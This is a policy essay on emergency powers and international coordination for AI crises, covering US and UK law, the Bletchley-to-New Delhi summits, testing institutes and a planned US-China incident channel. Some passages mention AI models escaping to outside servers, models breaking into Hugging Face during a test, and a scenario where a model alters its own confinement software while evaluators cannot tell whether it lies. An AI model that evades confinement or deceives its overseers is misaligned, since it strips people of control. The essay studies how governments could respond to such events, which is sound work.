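The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president decide where scarce materials and services go and make companies prioritise contracts needed for national defence. It also lets officials demand information. The Biden administration used the act to require AI companies to share safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). President Trump revoked the order behind that requirement before any court had ruled on whether the act authorised it.

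Using the act to stop a company's work would stretch it further. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might claim so much computing power for its own project that private frontier training became impossible. A literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but lawyers dispute whether it is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. One discouraging precedent is from 1952, when President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so.

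The main emergency economic law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, applies only to an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. After declaring an emergency, the president can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. This power could be used to stop a foreign gang from renting American chips, but it probably would not cover a model that escaped from a San Francisco laboratory to servers in Oregon. The law also exempts trade in "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked orders against the video app TikTok. A developer might argue that a model's weights are informational materials too.

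Trump's June 2026 order did not fill these gaps, because it gives the government no power to block a model launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). When the White House announced its industry accord in September, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

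### Britain's argument over a kill switch

Some British parliamentarians want ministers to have emergency powers specific to AI. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, from a Labour MP, would have allowed regulations under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to let ministers shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency". Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the intended trigger as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. The Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords as a "vital safety net", according to IT Pro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security*.

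*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in early September that UK ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. A week later the government rejected a "kill switch" for dangerous AI, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available abroad, according to the BBC report in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

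That argument is a good one against banning a model that criminals can reach through a foreign website. It is weaker when copies are running on machines in Slough, because switching off those machines stops those copies and may protect people in other countries. Britain would want other governments to do the same for it. A better objection is that closing a whole data centre could also cut off hospitals, so a well-drafted power would let officials isolate particular machines first.

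The government would also need to know whom to call. A clause in the same bill would make data centre operators give regulators details such as names and addresses (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026)). An organisation that runs its own agents can shut them down fastest, and the NCSC advises organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly (CIR Magazine's *NCSC*).

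Ministers have since moved towards inspecting AI companies. The bill first placed duties on organisations that might suffer attacks, but on 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that later regulations would set out the details. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the amendment as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and impose sanctions on those that refuse. The developer of a model used by an energy company could count as a critical supplier.

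Smith objects that ministers introduced this at the last stage for substantial changes, leaving Parliament little time to examine it. Smith also fears that friction will delay Britain's access to foreign models, and cites research showing that, compared with the United States, companies already delay or withhold 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The complaint about scrutiny is strong, because Parliament should not learn the extent of a power from later regulations. The figures are less alarming, since 93% of models reached Britain without a delay. The bill is not yet law. The Lords are due to consider the Commons' latest amendments on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

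### The price of calling it security

Treating AI as a matter of national security can bring money, speed and authority. A testing institute that warns of attacks on hospitals has a stronger case for funding than one that studies a distant problem. Security officials can reach the head of government quickly and share secrets that a consumer regulator may not be allowed to see. A company may also respond faster to an intelligence agency than to a ministry.

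Nuclear history shows the benefits and drawbacks of this approach. The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in 1942 and tested a bomb three years later. The project was kept secret from most of Congress, but Soviet spies still obtained the bomb's design. In 1946 the United States passed a law that ended nuclear cooperation even with Britain, its wartime partner, which then built its own bomb.

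Secrecy and control can also make ordinary people less safe. Until the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, so companies sold weakened versions abroad. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak codes, which allowed attackers to break into supposedly private connections. Extra funding can create risks too. American spending on biodefence rose several-fold after the anthrax letters of 2001. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a biodefence researcher at a US Army laboratory, and a larger programme would employ more people with that kind of access.

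Similar problems are appearing with AI. The Trump administration has not published its framework for testing frontier models. Conner (2026) says in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it is unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. An ally's institute could therefore lose access to a model under a rule its staff cannot read. Narayan told Parliament that Britain had spent weeks talking to the laboratories and the US government to keep its institute's access, including at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland. Britain's own cyber bill would restrict international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and its Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), according to Telecompaper.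 That leaves out Japan, India and China.

Security bodies can be fairly open. The NCSC belongs to an intelligence agency but publishes advice that any business can use, and Britain's AI Security Institute published its Zero Energy results. Governments could publish by default and keep only a short list of items secret, such as unrepaired software flaws and the details of a weapons test. Civilian regulators would keep responsibility for harms such as biased hiring software, which the institute no longer covers.

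### Keeping emergency powers from spreading

Governments often use emergency powers for purposes that few people had in mind when parliament approved them. In 2008 Britain used a 2001 anti-terrorism law to freeze the assets of Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank that was not suspected of terrorism. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and within weeks the authorities put 24 climate activists under house arrest before a UN conference. The French parliament kept extending the state of emergency until November 2017.

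Emergency powers over AI carry a particular danger, because a government that takes over a frontier model to contain it could then use it for surveillance, propaganda or hacking. An emergency law should therefore let officials stop and examine a model but forbid them to use it for anything else, a distinction the Civil Contingencies Act does not make.

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to agree on triggers for emergency powers before a crisis and to be democratically accountable for how they use those powers. An observable trigger, such as copies of a frontier model appearing on outside servers, would make it harder for a minister to invent or ignore an emergency. No list of triggers will cover every emergency, so the law could let ministers act without one for 48 hours, after which they would need a judge's approval.

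Time limits on emergency powers do little if the powers are easy to renew. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed requiring a larger legislative majority for each extension, rising to 80%. A government facing a real emergency could probably win the first extension, but would struggle to make the emergency permanent.

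Review by parliament or the courts works only if the reviewers can see what ministers did. In February 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could examine national security directions under the cyber bill even when ministers had redacted them, and the minister said yes. Spencer raised the matter again two weeks later, after receiving a letter (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*, 2026). Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can read secret material, could receive every order in full. The government could then publish the orders, the evidence and the cost within, say, six months, leaving out only what would still help an attacker.

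### When only the company understands the system

A minister deciding whether to use these powers needs to know what the model is doing, and the developer may be the only one who can find out. The developer also has reasons to play down the danger, since it would lose customers in a shutdown and an admission could be used against it in court.

The US government was in this position in 2010, when a BP oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. BP had the equipment and the engineers, and its fines would depend partly on how much oil had escaped. For weeks the official estimate was 5,000 barrels a day. After government scientists began to measure the flow themselves, the estimate rose to more than 50,000. The government still needed BP to close the well, but it could now judge the size of the leak for itself.

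An AI security institute could play the same role if it had practised reading the developer's logs and already had a copy of the model, or could get one within hours. Evaluators working inside the company would know which engineer to ask. The government could also call in engineers from a rival laboratory. They would understand the technology best, but they would see a competitor's secrets and might gain from its misfortune, so the government would have to bind them to secrecy and consult more than one of them.

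Even the developer may not understand its own system. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, the model suggests improvements to the software that confines it, and the company's scientists can't always tell why the changes work. The model seems helpful, but the evaluators don't believe they could tell if it were lying, and asking the company more questions would not settle whether it is.

In that case, ministers could require the developer to show within a few hours that it controlled every copy of the model. If it could not, officials would isolate the model, keep its logs and leave its weights intact. If the alarm proved false, the government could compensate the company for lost revenue. Isolation would be easy to reverse if the model was still used only inside the company, but would do much more harm if hospitals relied on the model. Governments could require developers to show, before supplying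 a model to hospitals, that the hospitals could manage without it for a few days.

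## What did the 2023 UK summit and its successors build?

National emergency powers apply only within a country's borders, so governments have also tried to deal with AI risks together. Since 2023 they have done this most visibly at a series of short summits attended by national leaders, ministers and the heads of AI companies. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. That summit produced a joint warning about frontier models, a plan for governments to test them and an international scientific report. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi continued some of this work, but investment and access to AI took up more and more of the agenda. None of the four produced a procedure for handling an AI crisis.

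### What a summit can do

Diplomats can negotiate about a technology for years without a head of government ever reading the file. UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and had produced no treaty by the time of Bletchley, nine years later. A summit can do several things faster:

- It puts a risk on leaders' desks, because a prime minister who has to give a speech about AI needs a briefing first.
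- It fixes shared terms, so that governments are at least arguing about the same thing.
- It sets a deadline, since nobody wants to arrive with nothing to announce.
- It brings rival states and private companies into one room.
- It can found bodies that go on working after the leaders have gone home.

Summit declarations are usually political statements, and a government that ignores one risks little more than embarrassment. Summits have no power to make law or verify that participants keep their promises.

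The deadline worked well at Bletchley, where the participating countries agreed a text less than five months after Britain announced the meeting in June 2023. In the last week of October, the British government published a paper on the risks of frontier AI, and seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, published their safety policies. President Biden signed his executive order on AI two days before the summit opened. The summit probably sped up some of these documents, though Biden's order would have come at some point anyway.

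### A deliberately narrow agenda

The British government set five objectives for the summit, which it listed in an introduction, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023):

1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action;
2. a process for international collaboration on safety;
3. safety measures that individual organisations should take;
4. areas for joint research, including how to test models and what standards to set;
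5. examples of how safe development would let people use AI for good.

The 2023 UK summit concentrated on misuse of AI, such as to help with a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control over AI. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to domestic policy and to existing forums such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. To keep the discussion focused, the organisers planned for about 100 participants, although about 150 came.

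The 2023 summit had reason to focus on frontier AI, since it lasted only two days and other forums were already working on bias and misinformation. Weeks before the event, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls for a broader agenda. The narrow focus looks better now than it did in 2023. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, delegates regarded the models of the day as "relatively easily controlled", but less than three years later OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

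### The invitation to China

Sunak's most disputed decision was to invite China. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to him a week before the summit asking him to withdraw the invitation, according to City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*. She wanted Britain to work with its allies instead. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers.

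Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) acknowledges that the invitation to China seemed to contradict British policy. Britain had barred the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks, and its security chiefs had warned publicly about China's growing technical abilities. But China was a leading AI country and already had detailed rules for the technology, so an agreement without it would have left out much of the problem. China's attendance was uncertain almost until the summit began. The United States had just tightened export controls on advanced AI chips, and a day later Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed "unilateral coercive measures".

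China attended the summit and signed the declaration. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said that those who had opposed the invitation and those who had thought China would never agree "were wrong". He was right that an agreement was possible. Britain also gave up little to get it, because China gained no access to Western models or test results. Truss's doubt about whether China would follow the rules is harder to assess, because the declaration contained no rules specific enough to check compliance against.

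The Bletchley summit usefully included Kenya, Indonesia, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia as well as China. CSIS counts these four among nine countries there that belonged to none of the main existing groups working on AI.

### What the declaration says

Two weeks before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak was lobbying other countries to accept the phrase "catastrophic harm". He largely succeeded. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by 28 countries and the EU, says that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and explains that the risks are hard to predict partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. New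 Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

The declaration also gave governments a common definition of frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. This definition stays current as the technology advances, but it is much less useful as a legal test, because a developer could not tell from it whether a particular model was covered.

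The passages on cooperation are looser than those on risk. Countries resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the dangers. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in a text of about three pages, and the signatories recognised that their approaches might differ. They set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own national policies. They gave only one date, saying they looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

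Such wording was probably necessary to get both the United States and China to sign. It is still useful, because a diplomat who raises loss of control with Beijing can point out that China has already agreed in writing that the problem exists.

### A plan to test models

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies or company divisions agreed on testing. The group included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and France's Mistral, but not China or any Chinese company. Sunak described the governments as "like-minded".

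The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out a plan for governments to make sure that outside experts test frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after release, especially for abilities that threaten national security. Governments would also work towards shared methods and, when it was safe, share results with other countries where the model would be used. Nearly every undertaking is worded as something governments "plan" to do. A country that imported American models had no right to the results, though it could ask for them.

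Companies separately agreed to support independent testing of "the next iteration of their models", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Read strictly, this commitment covered only one generation of models.

The plan led to testing by Britain's new institute and by one the United States announced around the same time. But it gave Britain nothing to enforce when Anthropic, one of the companies at the session, reportedly withheld a model in 2026.

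### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley also backed regular reports on what scientists know about frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, to lead the writing. The participating countries would nominate expert advisers. Sunak took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose assessments give governments a common scientific basis for climate talks.

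An interim version of the International AI Safety Report was ready for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition, with more than a hundred contributors, came out in January 2025, a week before the Paris summit. A second followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The report is one of Bletchley's most durable products, and the later summits helped by giving the writers dates to work towards.

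The comparison with the IPCC has limits. An IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, and governments approve its summary line by line, which makes it awkward for them to deny the findings later. The AI report is produced much faster and its writers decide what it says, so a minister who dislikes a conclusion can more easily disown it. Even an annual report can quickly fall out of date. An edition from February 2026 could not have covered that year's Zero Energy results.

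### What Bletchley left out

According to the chair's summary, military AI was "not the main subject of discussion on either day". Participants mainly referred to a separate meeting on it, which the Netherlands and South Korea had held that February. In August, before the guest list was settled, UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (2023) reported the views of the Labour MP Darren Jones, who thought China ought to attend but expected military questions to be off the agenda if it did.

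CSIS noticed a similar gap in the discussion of cyberattacks, which seemed to cover only criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. In Washington, much of the concern about AI and cybersecurity centred on China. The hosts had worked hard to bring the United States and China to the summit and had good reason to avoid an argument between them. But as a result, the summit avoided discussing how an AI incident could set states against each other.

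The summit did not create a crisis procedure either. The declaration, the chair's summary and the testing plan contain no definition of an AI incident, no named contact in each government and no request that countries warn each other if a model escapes. In November 2023 such an emergency seemed remote, and the governments had only just agreed that the risk existed. But a list of phone numbers would have been easy to set up, and China could have joined it without revealing anything about its models.

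The participants postponed their most ambitious ideas. Some suggested that governments should presume certain models dangerous until developers had proved them safe. Others wanted testing to begin during training, companies' voluntary promises to become legally binding, or AI that runs critical infrastructure to have an "infallible off-switch". One group wanted to define which decisions people should never hand over to AI. Participants also worried about open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released, as the chairs of the discussions noted in summaries published by the UK government (2023).

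Countries agreed to return to the tougher ideas at later summits in Korea and France. No international rule on any of these ideas has followed, and three years later Liam Byrne's Commons committee found that several were still missing from Britain's arrangements.

### Seoul: companies write their own thresholds

South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the second summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, much of it online. Only ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and most were Western. The more important result was a promise by sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China, to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. Each framework would set out how the company measured severe risks, what level of risk it considered intolerable, and what it would do to stay below that level. In the extreme case, a company that could not keep the risk below that level would not develop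 or release the model.

Many of the companies had met the deadline by the Paris summit, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. That is a good record for a voluntary promise, and the frameworks gave governments and researchers documents to compare and criticise. But each company sets its own threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it, and can rewrite its framework later.

Governments in Seoul also signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Six months later, the statement led to a network of testing institutes.

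### Paris: action instead of safety

President Macron dropped "safety" from the title of the third summit and called it the AI Action Summit. On 10 and 11 February 2025, it brought together more than 1,000 participants, including several dozen heads of state, from over 100 countries. Its themes were investment, culture, the environment and wider access to AI. France announced commitments of more than €109 billion for AI in France.

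Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the final declaration. The United States and Britain refused. The Trump administration reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation, diversity and the environment. At the summit, Vice President Vance warned against "excessive regulation" (DW, 2025). A British spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security".

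The refusal drew strong criticism at home and abroad (Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* collects some of it), but others objected to the text. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, urged countries not to sign the text because it was too vague. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Much of the work on loss of control had moved to side events, where Bengio presented his report. CSIS also heard from European officials who were considering calling for an end to AI summits so that governments could concentrate on existing efforts, such as those at the UN.

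### New Delhi: almost everyone signs

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first in the series held outside the richer economies. It brought together heads of state and technology executives for five days and ended with a "$200 billion boost" in investment, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). The government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reports that India also set a Guinness World Record when 250,946 people took a "responsible AI" pledge within 24 hours.

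The declaration won far more support than any before it. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Indian embassy in Belgrade, lists 87 countries as supporters, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The Indian government later raised the total to 91.

The declaration won such wide agreement because it commits its signatories to so little. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". On security, the signatories note that a better understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. Britain's signature is hard to reconcile with its refusal to sign the Paris text, which it considered too weak on national security. The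 American position is easier to understand, since the New Delhi text emphasises national sovereignty and industry-led measures.

Frontier developers also made a new set of voluntary commitments in New Delhi, but unlike the earlier ones, these deal largely with data on how people use AI (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, 2026). Such data could help economists who study jobs, but governments could not use it to tell whether a model had become dangerous.

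### The testing institutes form a network

The institutes set up after the Bletchley summit formed an international network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network's founding statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Government of Canada, 2024), describes the members as technical bodies that aim to advance AI safety.

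A year later the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, so the change may have made it easier to keep the Americans involved.

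The network's new purpose is narrower, but its members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first practical guidance on evaluating models well. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance, which covers choosing a suitable test, recording what happened, keeping results comparable and getting a model to show the most it can do. These details matter when governments compare results. If one institute gives a model better tools or more time than another does, the two may reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and their ministers may argue about a danger that only one institute has measured properly.

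Individual members have worked on related problems. France's institute advises evaluators who are short of time to start by asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. Canada's institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible about their methods while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Singapore's institute examines how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and users, as well as the model inside it. The network plans to work on AI agents next.

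The network has two large gaps for crisis planning. China is not a member, and the network's published work covers measurement, not emergencies. If a model escaped, an institute in Tokyo could probably get useful advice from its counterpart in London, because the staff know each other and use similar methods, but the guidance doesn't oblige either institute to contact the other or to respond.

### How the promises have held up

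| Promise | What followed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding of frontier risks (Bletchley) | 28 countries and the EU warned of possible catastrophic harm | The New Delhi Declaration contains no such warning |
| Government testing before release (Bletchley) | Britain and the United States set up institutes, and companies gave them access | Access is still voluntary |
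| A scientific report (Bletchley) | First full edition in January 2025 | Second edition published in February 2026 |
| Further discussion of tougher rules (Bletchley) | No international rule | Each country decides for itself |
| Company safety frameworks (Seoul) | Many companies published one before Paris | Thresholds differ, and companies can change them |
| Cooperation between institutes (Seoul) | A network formed in November 2024 | Renamed without "safety"; first joint guidance in 2026 |
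| Further summits (Bletchley) | Seoul, Paris and New Delhi | Geneva in June 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028 |

The bodies created around the summits have lasted better than the declarations. Leaders can replace a declaration at the next summit, whereas an institute has staff, a budget and work in progress. Bletchley does not deserve all the credit, because Britain already had a taskforce on frontier AI and would probably have built a testing body without a summit. The American institute and the network are better evidence of what the summits added.

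### The critics and the defenders

Critics have objected to Bletchley's guest list since 2023. Most of the civil society groups that came to London for the summit met at the British Library because they were not invited to Bletchley Park. Some argued that large companies had taken over the idea of AI safety and were using distant dangers to distract from present ones. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made a milder version of the argument on the first day. She asked whether a faulty algorithm that threw an older man off his healthcare plan was not "existential for him".

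The complaint is fair, because people who lose benefits to a bad algorithm need a remedy as much as anyone, but it is weaker as a criticism of one meeting. The British government had said which other forums it thought should deal with such harms, and the chair's summary recorded many participants' view that governments should tackle them with the same urgency. It was also hard to leave out the companies, because only they can hand over their models. A better guest list might have included them along with more people who had no stake in their success.

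A second criticism is that the promises were voluntary. Defenders can answer that no binding agreement was available in November 2023. The EU had not yet finished its AI Act, and neither Washington nor Beijing would have accepted inspections. Voluntary promises produced published safety frameworks and access to models within months, while a treaty would have taken years. This answer was good in 2023 but is less convincing after three more summits, none of which made a promise about frontier models binding.

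The drift towards trade and investment is the most serious criticism of the summits because it concerns their purpose. Defenders of the Paris and New Delhi summits would say that most countries have no frontier AI developer and care far more about whether they can afford the technology than about a Californian company losing control of a model. They would also argue that the prospect of investment persuades leaders to attend. Several G7 leaders stayed away from Bletchley, while dozens of heads of state went to Paris.

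These complaints conflict. A summit with 87 countries represents more of the people AI affects, but it is harder to find precise wording that all of them will sign. Size is only part of the explanation, since the American government also changed between Seoul and Paris. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that even a better-designed summit could overcome the leading powers' conflicting interests. For the narrower task of preparing for an AI crisis, a small meeting of the states with frontier laboratories and large data centres would probably achieve more than another global declaration.

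### Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026). BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement by the Swiss communications office, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and to make its use safe and responsible. The Swiss government's delegate for the summit, Fabiola Gianotti, spent ten years leading CERN, a physics laboratory that many governments fund jointly.

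People in Switzerland are already pressing for the 2027 Geneva summit to produce more than a statement. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), a report on the Swiss foundation's consultation, found clear frustration with summits that agree on principles and then do not carry them out. In November, the Swiss member of parliament Gerhard Andrey likewise wrote in *Parldigi direkt* (Andrey, 2026) that Geneva must not end with just a nice group photo.

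The Swiss have left room on the agenda for new developments, and governments can hold preparatory events until the summer. Crisis response is not one of the two published priorities, but it could fit under one of them, safe use. The timing is also good, because the Geneva meeting comes five months before the G20 summit at which Britain hopes to reach its own agreement on AI.

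## How can rival states warn each other of an AI incident?

Rival states can warn each other through an incident channel if the people at both ends know what to report and whom to tell. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up. By 6 December neither government had announced that it was working, and they had published almost none of the rules it would need. Earlier hotlines show which rules matter most, but they connected governments that controlled the weapons themselves, whereas a company may be the first to know of an AI incident.

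### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American administration. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis' *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that this was mainly because both governments sent generalists who had neither technical knowledge of frontier models nor authority over them. That probably contributed, but new presidents often drop their predecessors' dialogues regardless of who attends them.

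China announced an AI dialogue as one result of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, but Washington at first issued no matching statement. On 20 September, in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to China's vice premier, He Lifeng, that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Bessent presented this as a line of communication, not a treaty. The Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although this is the issue Beijing has pressed hardest to reopen.

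Xi's state visit to Washington ended five days later with an agreement on AI, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes in three sentences of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces would separately conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

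The White House's statement on the same deal used "SI", for "super intelligence", where China's used "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use the new term, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but Chinese statements have continued to use the old one. The difference could matter in a rule about which incidents to report, because an American official might read "SI incident" as covering only the most advanced models, while a Chinese official might include a faulty chatbot.

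### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He gave two versions of the commitment, both quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that people would be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, but also that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

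Using a drone that picks its own target in a small border clash would break the broad promise but perhaps not the narrow one. Either promise would go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

China's account is vaguer. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), a readout reproduced by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, says Xi called on both countries to prevent AI's security risks and keep AI "always under human control", but it doesn't mention military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) adds that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work nine days after the meeting.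 For now, it is best treated as an understanding that the United States has described in detail and China has not contradicted.

### Did the November dialogue take place?

The leaders discussed AI in November, but neither government has announced a separate session of the dialogue. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Washington could therefore count the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange. It could also point to the talks in Manhattan, which China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Neither meeting is known to have settled how the channel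 would operate.

The channel has only been promised so far. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public document specified who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. Officials may have settled some of these details in private, but AI companies and cloud providers would need to know some of them too, because much of the information about an incident would have to come from them.

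### What earlier hotlines did

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Americans needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The link opened in August 1963. It carried text rather than speech because leaders feared that a hurried conversation through interpreters would cause misunderstandings.

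The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy launched aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders could see the planes taking off but could not tell why, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate.

In 1971 the two countries also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The word "unexplained" is especially useful for AI because it requires a government to report an incident before it knows what happened.

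Nuclear risk reduction centres followed in 1988, one in the US State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. Their staff worked around the clock and mostly exchanged routine notices, such as advance warning of missile tests. This gave both sides constant practice and a working line for new problems. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the centres for serious cyber incidents as well. The Obama administration used them in October 2016 to warn Moscow about Russian interference in the American election, though a hotline can't make the recipient change course.

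A warning can also reach a government without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice to the radar crews.

### When nobody picks up

America's experience with China is more discouraging. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American officials spent hours calling Chinese counterparts who did not answer. The two defence ministries agreed to install a direct telephone link in 2008. But in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. China later said that the United States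 had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

China's silence on crisis lines has at least two possible explanations, which call for different remedies. Chinese officers may be unable to speak until the party's leaders have settled on a position, which takes time. In that case, a line that requires only an acknowledgement could work, because a duty officer can confirm receipt without taking a position. The silence may also be a deliberate way of putting pressure on Washington, since Chinese officials have argued that crisis lines encourage American patrols near their coast by making them safer. In that case, better equipment won't help.

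An AI channel has a somewhat better chance. China gains little from discouraging American warnings about an escaped model, which could do as much harm in China as in the United States. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, sees the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts as a sign that both sides want more durable stability, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The hardest test for the channel will be an alert that arrives during a quarrel over something else, such as Taiwan.

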